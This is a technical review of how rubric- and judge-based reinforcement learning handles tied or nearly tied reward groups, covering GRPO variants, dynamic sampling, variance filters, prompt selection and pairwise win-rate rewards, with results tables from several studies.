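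Splitting is less useful when no response meets the criterion, since there is no good example to reward. The model may still be able to meet it when told to. In a test on 100 of these cases, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model met the criterion 1 per cent of the time without help and 91 per cent of the time when the prompt stated it. *RuACT* therefore adds up to three unmet criteria to the prompt and generates one guided response. If that response earns a higher total reward than every ordinary one, the model is trained to assign the same token probabilities without the added criteria as it would with them. In training, 45 per cent of guided responses passed this check. The rest may have met the added criteria at the expense of others.

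The table gives average scores on four medical and science benchmarks, as graded by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 56.5 |
| GRPO with reweighted criteria | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| Saturated criteria split | 47.0 | 57.3 |
| Unmet criteria taught | 46.3 | 57.6 |
| Both | 47.2 | 59.1 |

On the larger model, splitting criteria was no better than reweighting them. Combining the two methods did clearly better, mostly because of the ResearchQA benchmark, where the combination scored 69.4 and the individual methods scored 64.6 and 66.1. The table doesn't report the variation between training runs, so some of this gain could be luck. Both methods also need extra generation and judging.

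### Updating the rubric as the model improves

A checklist that separates responses early in training may stop doing so later. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, began by studying one Qwen3-8B model that alternates, in phases of fixed length, between answering prompts and learning to write rubrics. They tested it on 100 prompts every 200 steps. The share of tied groups stayed between 27 and 32 per cent up to step 800, then reached 44 per cent at step 1,000. Average test performance rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 over the second half of training.

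Their own method, RACE (Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution), first checks why a group's rewards barely differ. It measures how many three-word sequences the responses share and how similar the responses are in meaning. If the responses are nearly alike, RACE drops the group. If the responses vary but their rewards barely differ, it treats the rubric as the cause and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for later. When too many groups have high and nearly equal rewards, training switches from answering prompts to writing rubrics, and it switches back once the rubrics stop improving.

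In the rubric phase, the model writes several rubrics for a stored prompt, and the judge scores the two stored responses with each. If $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the leads of the higher-scoring response under the old and new rubrics, the new rubric earns

$$\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

If the old lead was 0.10, a rubric that gives a lead of 0.06 earns 0.6, and one that puts the other response ahead by 0.04 earns −0.4.

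This reward treats the old order as correct. When the old rubric gave all eight responses the same score, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which two to store and which counts as better, so the model is rewarded for rubrics that favour an arbitrarily chosen response. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that RACE beat the strongest method with fixed phases on all eight test tasks. Its rubrics also did better on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, which test whether a judge prefers the better answer, so the model seems to have learned more than arbitrary preferences.

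### Are the new differences worth rewarding?

Selecting criteria because they separate responses also selects for judge errors. Suppose all eight responses meet a proposed child criterion, but the judge gets 2 per cent of verdicts wrong. In 15 per cent of groups, at least one verdict will then differ and the criterion will pass the *RuACT* filter. These verdicts also enter the reward, so the error affects training. Even so, removing the filter lowered the average score on the two medical benchmarks from 47.1 to 46.8.

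*RuACT* includes a direct test of whether the added differences reflect quality. The researchers took 300 new groups of responses and compared the order of the rewards with the preferences of an independent judge, counting a tied reward as half right:

| Criteria | Response pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matching child criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
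| With shuffled child criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled criteria separated the most pairs but agreed least with the judge, so a low tie rate is poor evidence of a good checklist. The matching child criteria added only a little information. They broke many ties, but by these figures about 62 per cent of the separated pairs were in the right order both with and without them.

Another worry is that training drifts away from what the rubric's writers valued. POW3R's limits of 0.67 and 1.5 allow some drift, since a criterion with a weight of 2 can rise to 3.0 and overtake one in the same category that falls from 4 to 2.7. Tyagi and colleagues reply that the category shares stay fixed and that their models improved when scored with the original weights, which they always use for evaluation. For all three image models, the share of responses that met every required criterion was also 1.8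 to 2.3 points higher than with the fixed weighted sum.

The item response method departs further from what the rubric's writers intended because it ignores the points they assigned. It assumes that all criteria reflect one underlying quality. A safety warning that good and bad responses omit equally often would get a low discrimination and count for little, even if the rubric gave it the most points. Yazdani and colleagues found that the score calculated with the original points still rose by 1.7 points on their main model, but an average can hide a loss on one important criterion. They suggest estimating several qualities at once for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

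*MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria based on the model's errors and tests the revisions on both original and altered cases to try to preserve what the first version required. With any of these methods, developers can check for drift by scoring a fixed set of responses with the original checklist throughout training and looking at each high-weight criterion separately.

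## Should tied and nearly tied groups be discarded?

Even a checklist that separates most responses leaves some groups tied, and those groups add nothing to the reward part of the update. An obvious response is to throw them away and use other prompts in their place. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, made this a standard part of training on mathematics problems under the name dynamic sampling. It works as follows:

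1. The software draws a batch of prompts, and the model writes a group of responses to each. The *DAPO* experiments used 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt.
2. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if not.
3. The software drops every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and puts the remaining groups into a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds too few groups for an update, the software returns to step 1 with new prompts.
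5. Once the buffer is full, the software computes the advantages and updates the model.

### What changes when a tied group is dropped

Suppose 16 of the 32 groups in a batch tie. Dropping them without replacement doesn't change the sum of the gradients. The update stays the same if the software still divides this sum by 32, but doubles if it divides by the 16 remaining groups.

DAPO averages the loss over tokens, so the effect of dropping tied groups also depends on the length of their responses. If the average covers all the tokens in the batch, half the groups are tied, and their responses are twice as long as the others, the tied groups contain two-thirds of the tokens, and dropping them triples the gradient. An optimizer such as Adam would largely cancel this factor if it were constant, but it changes from step to step with the number of tied groups and the length of their responses.

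Refilling the batch changes more, because the update now rests on 32 informative groups instead of 16, which halves the variance of the gradient estimate. It does not change the direction of the average update. Let $\pi_q$ be the chance of drawing prompt *q*, $u_q$ the chance that its group ties, $u$ the tied-group rate over all prompts, and $g_q$ the prompt's average gradient with ties counted as zero. Among the groups that survive, the prompt's share is $\pi_q(1-u_q)/(1-u)$ and its average gradient is $g_q/(1-u_q)$, so the expected update is

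$$\sum_q \frac{\pi_q(1-u_q)}{1-u}\cdot\frac{g_q}{1-u_q} \;=\; \frac{1}{1-u}\sum_q \pi_q\, g_q$$

The sum on the right is the expected update of ordinary GRPO. Dynamic sampling therefore acts much like ordinary GRPO with a batch size that grows as ties become more common. The equation leaves out the KL penalty, which DAPO doesn't use. With a penalty, tied groups still move the model towards the reference copy, and dropping them removes that effect.

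### The cost of refilling

If a share $u$ of groups ties, the software must sample $1/(1-u)$ groups on average to get one that doesn't. With rubric rewards, the judge also has to score every extra group before the software can tell whether it ties. The table shows the average cost of 32 informative groups of eight responses, with a checklist of seven criteria:

| Tied-group rate | Groups sampled per informative group | Judge calls, one per criterion | Judge calls, one per response |
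|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,792 | 256 |
| 7.7% | 1.08 | 1,941 | 277 |
| 50% | 2 | 3,584 | 512 |
| 85% | 6.67 | 11,947 | 1,707 |

The second row uses the rate of exact ties at the end of ConRub-Med's medical training, and the last row uses Aphale and Liu's estimate for a programming model that rarely succeeded.

Software that draws prompts only in whole batches can use more compute than this. If 7.7 per cent of groups are tied, a batch of 32 has a more than 90 per cent chance of containing at least one, so the software usually generates a second full batch to replace two or three groups. Drawing a few extra prompts at the start, or keeping the surplus groups for the next update, avoids most of this waste.

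### Does refilling pay?

In the *DAPO* experiments, dynamic sampling raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 42 to 50 per cent. This was the largest gain of the five changes to plain GRPO, which together raised the score from 30 to 50 per cent. However, *DAPO* added the changes one after another, with dynamic sampling last, so its gain might have been different without the other four.

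Yu, Zhang and colleagues also report that the extra sampling hardly lengthened training, because the model needed fewer updates and because the longest responses determine how long a step takes when all responses are generated in parallel. That argument applies less well to a hosted judge, since the developer pays for every call.

Later comparisons found smaller gains. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEEPS*, trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with groups of eight. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

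| Method | Score, 1.5B model | Responses | Hours | Score, 7B model | Responses | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 573,000 | 6.8 | 45.2 | 369,000 | 12.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.0 | 1,260,000 | 10.4 | 45.6 | 768,000 | 16.4 |
| LEEPS | 39.2 | 573,000 | 6.8 | 47.5 | 369,000 | 12.1 |

Dynamic sampling generated more than twice as many responses as GRPO and gained 1.0 and 0.4 points. LEEPS, which chooses its prompts before generating any responses, did better without the extra sampling.

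Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, counted how many responses each method needed to reach a target accuracy in mathematics, usually the best accuracy that GRPO achieved. DAPO never reached the target in two of eight settings, and needed 1.2 to 2.6 times as many responses as GRPO in the other six. But each DAPO update used three times as many responses as a GRPO update, so in those six settings DAPO reached the target in 12 to 60 per cent fewer updates. Dynamic sampling is therefore more attractive when updating the model takes most of the training time than when generating and judging responses does.

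### Groups that nearly tie

An exact-tie filter removes few groups if the rewards can take many values. In most of Zhang and colleagues' checklist runs, fewer than one group in ten had identical rewards throughout. Groups whose rewards are close but not identical pass the filter, and standard GRPO then gives them full-sized advantages. Some developers therefore require a minimum spread in each group's rewards.

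Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical conversations with a checklist for each case. They report that the rewards within a group often quickly became identical. Their software uses a group only if

$$\max_i r_i - \min_i r_i > \delta$$

and masks it otherwise. Masking removes the group from the loss without drawing a replacement, so it saves no generation or judging. The model's score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, rose from 7.0 to 27.5 per cent after training on about 2,000 conversations. This gain belongs to the whole method, which also includes retrieving similar cases to write the checklists, and says little about the mask.

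The right value of $\delta$ depends on the scale. On a five-point scale mapped to $[0, 1]$, one step is 0.25, so a threshold of 0.1 removes only exact ties, while a threshold of 0.3 removes every group whose scores are at most one step apart. On a scale from 0 to 100, also mapped to $[0, 1]$, a threshold of 0.1 removes groups whose scores span up to ten points.

Whether a group passes the threshold also depends on the checklist's total weight. If the responses differ only in whether they meet one Important criterion, the group passes a threshold of 0.1 on the sodium bicarbonate checklist but not on one with twice the total weight. ORBIT avoids this problem because it adds up the criteria's weights without dividing by their total. Its threshold is therefore a fixed number of points, which is a smaller share of the range on a long checklist than on a short one.

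Group size also matters, because the range of scores grows with the number of responses. If eight equally good responses get continuous scores with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.23 marks, their scores span 0.65 marks on average. With sixteen responses, the average span is 0.81 marks. A threshold that removes most groups whose scores differ only by noise when there are eight responses will therefore let more of them through when there are sixteen.

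### A threshold that adapts

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold relative to other groups. Its reward comes from the probability the model assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning, not from a judge, and gives more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most across the group. These rewards almost never tie exactly, so only a filter for near-ties has any effect.

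The filter computes the standard deviation of each token's probability across the group and averages the highest tenth of these values. It rejects the group if the average falls below a threshold, which the software regularly resets to a chosen percentile of recent values. Xu and colleagues separately use a rubric to reject groups. To pass, at least one response must meet each criterion, and each of the top quarter of responses by reward must meet at least 60 per cent of the criteria.

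They tested these parts on four tasks, with a 14-billion-parameter model for the first three and a seven-billion-parameter one for finance. The first two columns give win rates against the untrained model:

| Training | Revising scientific paragraphs | Medical questions | Contract review (macro-F1) | Financial questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 57.8% | 54.2% | 80.6 | 67.1% |
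| Reward and rubric gate | 61.6% | 56.1% | 80.8 | not used |
| Reward, gate and variance filter | 63.7% | 57.6% | 84.5 | 68.4% (no gate) |

The variance filter added between 1.3 and 3.7 points. Xu and colleagues found that filtering worked better as a single selection before training than as a continuous check. They kept the tenth of groups with the highest variance and about a tenth of the rest, which left 12.5 to 18 per cent of the prompts in the three larger datasets. In the smallest dataset, contract review, they used 200 of 330 prompts. Training on so few prompts saves a lot of computation, but the model must first write a group of responses to every prompt to measure its variance. The paper's claim of learning two to three times faster comes from runs with both filters switched off, so it reflects the effect of the reward rather than the filtering.

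A percentile filter doesn't depend on the unit of the scores, which removes part of the scale problem. But it rejects about the same share of groups whether most or hardly any are informative. If a rubric is saturated and the remaining score differences are mostly judge error, the filter keeps the groups with the largest errors.

### A judge's slip looks like an improvement

A threshold on spread can't separate real improvements from scoring errors, because seven 4s and one 5 have the same spread whether or not the 5 is deserved. Discarding all such groups removes signal as well as noise. Random false 5s would have cancelled out over many groups anyway, while deserved 5s keep pushing the model towards better responses. Once a model scores only 4s and 5s, a filter that requires a range above one mark discards every group. A filter that requires a standard deviation of at least 0.4 marks keeps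 groups of eight with at least two 4s and two 5s. But if 90 per cent of responses get a 5, it still discards two-thirds of the groups that aren't tied.

Telling the cases apart requires information beyond the scores, such as whether a second judge disagrees or whether the response that scored differently gets the same score when judged again. For the judge that mistakenly gives a 5 to one in ten responses worth a 4, only 17 per cent of the 5s were correct when good responses were rare. Judging a lone 5 again and accepting it only if it gets another 5 raises this to 67 per cent and requires one extra call per group. This works only if the judge's errors on the two calls are independent.

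### Choosing prompts before sampling

Filters applied after scoring save none of the compute used to generate and score a group. An alternative is to predict which prompts will tie. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRESO that does this from each prompt's past rewards and skips prompts predicted to be uninformative. Kim and colleagues object that such predictions can go out of date as the model changes.

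In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and found that only about 20 per cent of prompts produced groups whose responses received different rewards. For most of training, if all the responses to a prompt were correct in one pass through the data, they were all correct again in the next pass more than 80 per cent of the time for single requests and more than 90 per cent for longer conversations. Skipping prompts after one or two perfect passes therefore loses few useful groups. Liu and colleagues report that combining this rule with updating on only some of the responses saved substantial time without reducing performance.

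LEEPS also relies on past results, but it keeps trying prompts that have tied. It divides prompts into two pools. The first holds those whose latest group contained both right and wrong answers, and LEEPS samples them in proportion to $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of correct answers. The second holds new prompts and those whose latest group tied. LEEPS estimates a success rate for each prompt in this second pool from prompts with similar hidden states in the model, and gives priority to rarely tried prompts with estimates near 50 per cent.

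The sampler then sets the share $\rho$ of the batch that comes from the second pool so that

$$\rho\, q_{\text{explore}} + (1-\rho)\, q_{\text{exploit}} \approx \tau$$

where $q_{\text{explore}}$ and $q_{\text{exploit}}$ are the recent shares of informative groups from the second and first pools, and $\tau$ is a target such as 90 per cent. If half of the groups from the second pool are informative and 96 per cent of those from the first, 13 per cent of the batch comes from the second pool. Choosing the prompts takes about two seconds per training step.

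Kim and colleagues instead test each prompt with a few responses first. With groups of 16, their method, Pilot-Commit, generates eight responses to each of three times as many prompts as it needs. It then generates eight more only for prompts with a success rate between 12.5 and 75 per cent. To reach the target accuracy, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit with groups of 64 or 128, but only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many with groups of 16.

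A short test is less reliable with the small groups common in rubric training. Suppose every response has a 90 per cent chance of the top mark and otherwise gets the mark below, and the software stops sampling a prompt if its first four responses tie. This discards 40 per cent of the groups that would not have tied at eight responses. Each informative group then requires 15.6 responses on average, compared with 14.0 when every group is completed. Testing first saves responses when prompts differ more. If half the prompts always tie and responses to the other half are equally likely to get either of two marks, testing reduces the average from 16.1 to 13.1 responses per informative group.

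These prediction experiments all used rewards that a program can check exactly. When a judge assigns the scores, a sampler that favors high-variance prompts also favors prompts that the judge scores inconsistently. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 0.25 on each of two prompts, and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.05 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Sampling in proportion to the observed variance then picks the second prompt 2.5 times as often, although it provides no more useful training signal.

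### Learning from tied groups

Other researchers instead try to extract a signal from tied groups. Yu, Li and colleagues describe RL-ZVP, which builds advantages for these groups from the entropy of each token. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens.

*EP-GRPO* proposes a related method, partly because ties were common in its tests. With groups of eight on mathematics problems, 58.8 per cent of groups tied over a whole GRPO run, and the rate rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late. In a tied group, the method takes the direction of the update from the reward itself, so it encourages all-correct groups and discourages all-wrong ones. The update treats each token according to how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the reference copy. Yu, Li and colleagues report higher accuracy than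 GRPO on mathematics benchmarks.

There is some evidence that high entropy marks the important tokens. In one study, replacing the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in correct solutions reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the 5 per cent with the lowest. But entropy doesn't show whether a choice was right. In another test from the same study, a language model judged 51.5 per cent of the steps in wrong solutions to be correct, so discouraging every step in an all-wrong group would often punish sound reasoning.

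The approach is harder to apply to rubric scores because it needs a fixed threshold between good and bad responses. Encouraging eight correct mathematics answers is reasonable, but if eight essays all score 4 out of 5, it is unclear from the scores whether to encourage or discourage them. The developer could set a threshold, as CoRPO does, but a lenient judge, such as Han and colleagues' prompted judge, would score almost every response above it. Training on nearly every tied group would then reinforce whatever the model had just written.

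### Which prompts disappear from training?

A filter that removes exact ties keeps a larger share of groups from prompts of middling difficulty than from easy or hard ones, but it adds no bias of its own, because the tied groups would have contributed nothing under ordinary GRPO. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, 99 per cent of groups pass the filter at a success rate of 50 per cent, 57 per cent at 10 or 90 per cent, and 15 per cent at 2 or 98 per cent. Filters that reject groups whose rewards differ do add bias, as do samplers that choose some prompts more often than others.

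Kim and colleagues defend this preference by showing that the gradient is largest when a group splits evenly. By Bay and Yearick's formula, an even split in a group of eight moves the model 1.5 times as far as a lone success, if the gradients of good and bad responses differ equally in both cases. But a larger movement is not necessarily more useful, because a lone success on a hard prompt may reinforce something the model rarely does. Pilot-Commit partly allows for this by rejecting easy prompts more readily than hard ones, because hard prompts tend to become more informative as the model improves.

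ORBIT tested difficulty filtering with rubric scores. Before training, Wang and colleagues scored eight responses to each of 2,082 prompts and removed the easy prompts. The model trained on all the prompts scored 20.2 per cent on HealthBench-Hard. The score was 19.7 per cent with the 1,403 prompts whose average score was at most 0.75, and 14.5 per cent with the 701 at or below 0.5. Each prompt was used about the same number of times in every run, so runs with fewer prompts were shorter. The moderate filter cut training steps by about a third and lowered the score by only 0.5 percentage points. The strict filter's larger drop may come from the shorter training as well as the missing prompts.

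Removing easy criteria instead of easy prompts gave three scores, ranging from 17.9 to 19.9 per cent. All three are below the unfiltered run's 20.2 per cent, although Wang and colleagues write that removing easy criteria consistently improved performance.

Permanently removing a prompt is riskier than skipping it for a while. Pilot-Commit stops testing a prompt once all its pilot responses are correct. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose in 2 per cent of its responses to a medical question. Eight pilot responses would contain no such error 85 per cent of the time, and the prompt would then drop out of training with the fault uncorrected. LEEPS keeps such prompts as candidates and can return to them later.

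## Would comparing the responses with one another work better?

Most of the methods so far have the judge assess one response at a time. A judge can also read two responses side by side and pick the better one, which may reveal a difference between responses that would both get a 4. GRPO still needs one number per response. The usual choice is the win rate, the share of the other responses in its group that a response beats:

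$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[i \succ j]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[i \succ j]$ is 1 if the judge prefers response *i* to response *j*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the judge puts eight responses in a strict order. The best one wins all seven of its comparisons, the next best wins six, and so on down to none. The win rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so standard GRPO gives the responses advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53. In a group of size G, the best response gets

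$$\sqrt{\frac{3(G-1)}{G+1}}$$

which is 1.63 for sixteen responses and never exceeds 1.73.

These advantages depend only on the order of the responses. Eight essays that range from excellent to unreadable get the same advantages as eight that differ only in punctuation. If the judge must always name a winner, the whole group can't tie, because each of the eight responses would need 3.5 of the 28 wins. This prevents ties even in groups whose responses should tie.

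Letting the judge answer "same" brings back ties and the magnification of small differences. If it prefers one response to each of the other seven and calls those seven equal, the win rates take only two values, and the advantages are again +2.65 for the preferred response and −0.38 for each of the others. If the judge must pick a winner in every pair, the best response gets only +1.53, but arbitrary choices among the seven equal responses spread their advantages from +1.09 to −1.53.

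Win rates make single errors less damaging. One wrong verdict changes the win rates of two responses by one seventh each, or about 0.44 in advantage, whereas one mistaken 5 among seven 4s gives that response an advantage of +2.65. If 10 per cent of verdicts in a strict order flip at random, real differences still contribute about five times as much variance to the win rates as errors do. Part of this stability comes from making more judge calls. The same 28 calls would be enough to score each of the eight responses three times.

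Comparison may also have a benefit that repeated scoring lacks. A judge may be stricter in one call than in the next, which can put separately scored responses in the wrong order. When both responses are in the same call, the strictness applies to both and largely cancels out.

### Ranks computed from existing scores

A developer can also turn scores into ranks without judging the responses again, as the GRPO variant GOPO does. Equal scores get equal ranks, so eight 4s still tie. Seven 4s and one 5 become two ranks, and the advantages are still +2.65 for the 5 and −0.38 for each 4.

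Replacing scores with ranks changes the advantages only when the scores take at least three values. In the earlier group of four 9s, three 8s and a mistaken 1, standard GRPO gives the 9s a lead of only 0.39 over the 8s. With ranks, where responses with equal scores share their average rank, this lead grows to 1.67 and the response with the 1 gets −1.67. Ranking is therefore an easy way to protect against stray marks, but it treats a difference of 0.01 like a difference of five marks if no other score lies in between.

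### The cost of comparing

Comparing every response with every other takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, and the number doubles if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Developers use both orders because judges often favour a response for its position in the prompt. The table shows judge calls per prompt, with the figures for both orders in brackets:

| Scheme | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
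| Separate scores | 8 | 16 |
| All pairs | 28 (56) | 120 (240) |
| Swiss-system tournament, approximate | 12 (24) | 32 (64) |
| One reference response | 7 (14) | 15 (30) |
| Disjoint pairs | 4 (8) | 8 (16) |

A Swiss-system tournament pairs responses with similar records over several rounds, as in chess. In the reference method, the software picks one response from the group and the judge compares each of the others with it. In the disjoint-pairs method, each response takes part in only one comparison.

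Schemes that make fewer comparisons bring back some of the coarseness. If the verdict is only win or loss, all responses that beat the reference tie, and so do all that lose to it. When the software picks the reference at random from a strictly ordered group of eight, half of the response pairs tie on average. If it picks the best response, the other seven all lose, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the reference an advantage of +2.65. With disjoint pairs, the second-best response has a one in seven chance of being paired with the best and marked as a loss.

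### Win rates for images

The clearest experiment on win rates comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. When a reward model scored each image separately, its scores rose throughout training while the images got worse. Training with HPSv2 as the reward model made the colours garish, and training with UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark.

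They blame the "illusory advantage" and write that the gradient grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$. But the scores' distances from the mean shrink along with $\sigma$, so close scores alone don't enlarge the update, though they do let minor differences, including ones caused by the reward model's biases, determine its direction.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues compare every pair of images once and use each image's win rate as its reward. They credit part of the benefit to the larger variance of win rates, but GRPO cancels that variance when it divides by the standard deviation. Win rates do change the relative sizes of the gaps between images, and comparison may also put the images in a better order.

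One of their tests separates these two effects. They converted UnifiedReward's separate scores into win rates, which amounts to ranking the images, and left the reward model unchanged. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, checks whether images contain what the prompt asked for, and GenEval is an older test of the same kind:

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 |
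| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Ranking the existing scores added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, and comparing the images directly added another 5.14. Wang and colleagues call the switch to relative rewards the key to stable training, because ranking alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but the benchmark scores suggest that better verdicts mattered more. A different model, UnifiedReward-Think, made the direct comparisons, so the 5.14 points can't all be due to comparing.

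Random errors did little harm. When the software flipped each verdict with a probability of 10 per cent, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92. This test does not cover consistent bias, such as a judge that favours brighter pictures.

The comparisons required more requests, but the server handled many at once, so the time grew by a smaller factor than the number of requests. For groups of eight, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. For groups of sixteen, it took 480 requests instead of 64, and 22 seconds instead of 5.

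### Win rates for stories and health advice

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) applied win rates to individual rubric criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, and a frozen copy of the same model compared the stories on one criterion at a time. Training began with a single criterion and gained another every 100 steps. The newest criterion received half of the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. The method subtracts the group mean from the weighted win rates without dividing by the standard deviation.

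They also trained models with absolute scores, and with all the criteria from the start. The first two columns give win rates against the untrained model on two writing benchmarks, and LechMazur is a writing test that scores stories separately. The last column gives the improvement on HealthBench over the untrained model:

| Reward | Criteria | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 | LechMazur | HealthBench |
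|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | All at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 | +8.26% |
| Win rates | All at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 | not reported |
| Absolute scores | Added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 | +13.40% |
| Win rates | Added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 | +14.60% |

Using win rates raised the FictionBench result by 12 points when all the criteria were used at once and by 18 points when they were added gradually. On LechMazur, the gain was only 1.3 to 1.7 points. FictionBench, like the training reward, compares stories in pairs, which may favour models trained that way. But human judges found an improvement too. Three professional annotators made 500 comparisons each and preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5 per cent of them. They did not compare the full method's stories with those of a model trained on absolute scores.

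The order of the criteria made a large difference. Across three random orders, the win rate ranged from 73.9 to 81.0 per cent on FictionBench and from 51.4 to 72.1 per cent on Creative Writing V3. The range on Creative Writing V3 is wider than the gain from comparing responses, so only the FictionBench gain clearly exceeds the variation from ordering.

On HealthBench, win rates added little once the software introduced the criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the kind of criteria HealthBench uses. A judge can check fairly directly whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, whereas "a clear plot structure" is easier to recognize by comparing responses. If they are right, comparison helps less with well-defined medical checklists than with essays or stories.

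They also argue for comparing one criterion at a time. If an overall verdict gives each of $K$ criteria equal weight, a close comparison carries only about $1/K^2$ as much information about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, or about 1/169 with 13 criteria. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons per criterion, or 364 once all 13 are in use.

### One reference response

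Writing-Zero, a method for training models to write, avoids comparing every pair of responses. Its algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, randomly picks one response from the group as the reference, and the judge compares every other response with it (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Rubric System*). The number of comparisons therefore grows in proportion to the size of the group rather than its square.

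Jia and colleagues use this scheme with graded verdicts. The judge first identifies how a response differs from the reference, then writes weighted criteria about those differences, following a fixed set of general principles. On each criterion it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (much worse than the reference) to 2 (much better), and the software averages the verdicts:

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

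If the criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the verdicts are 1, 0 and −2, the response scores 0.1, slightly better than the reference. Software also checks requirements such as word count and adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Because the weighted average can take many values, two responses that both beat the reference don't have to tie. However, the judge writes new criteria for each pair, so the rewards within a group don't all measure the same thing.

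They trained an in-house model with 235 billion parameters, far larger than those in most of these studies, using three rewards and otherwise identical settings:

| Benchmark | Trained reward model | Separate rubric scores | Comparison with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
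| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Both rubric rewards follow the same principles, so the difference between their results is a fairly direct test of whether comparing responses works better than scoring them separately. Comparison led by 1.9 points, but more than half of that lead comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. Comparison did slightly worse on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The results include no measure of variation between training runs.

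The evidence that comparison improves the judge itself is firmer. On four collections of response pairs with known preferences, the judge picked the preferred response 89.4 per cent of the time on average when it listed the differences between the responses before comparing them. It averaged 87.5 per cent when it compared them without listing differences first, and 86.1 per cent when it scored them separately.

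Jia and colleagues describe the added training time as small, but in their own breakdown, judging takes 21 minutes of a 48-minute step, more than the 16 minutes for generating the responses. The judge ran on 128 processors. Even a scheme with one comparison per response can therefore take a lot of time and computation if the judge is large and has to write its own criteria.

### Comparing only the tied groups

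When a checklist separates the responses in most groups, a developer can compare responses directly only in the groups that tie. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combined this idea with a finer way of judging criteria. It trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,166 prompts, mostly medical, using groups of eight responses and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. Three commercial models independently proposed criteria, and each checklist included only the content criteria that all three had proposed, plus two general ones on factual accuracy and appropriateness. Half of the checklists had the maximum of twelve criteria.

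A yes/no criterion gives the same verdict to a response that omits the dose and one that states a wrong dose. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the judge label each criterion correct, missing or wrong, worth 1, 0 and −1. The reward is the average over all $k$ criteria:

$$r = \frac{n_{\text{correct}} - n_{\text{wrong}}}{k}$$

They subtract a penalty from very long responses. Before this penalty, a checklist with twelve criteria allows 25 different rewards, instead of the 13 that a yes/no checklist allows. The third label can also create ties, because a response with two correct points and one wrong one earns 1/3, the same as a response with one correct point and two missing ones. A yes/no checklist would give these responses 2/3 and 1/3.

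Three-state scoring hardly changed how often whole groups tied. With yes/no verdicts on the same criteria, 4.8 per cent of groups tied over the first 339 updates, compared with 4.4 per cent over the first 322 in the full method's run. The more likely benefit is that a model loses credit for false claims and can't raise its score simply by mentioning everything. Towards the end of training, responses averaged 5,223 tokens with yes/no verdicts and 4,738 with three states.

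The comparison step works as follows:

1. If all eight final rewards are exactly equal, the software shuffles the responses into four pairs.
2. The judge sees the question, the criteria and both responses, and answers A, B or "same". It then repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order.
3. If it prefers the same response both times, the winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. Otherwise both get 0.

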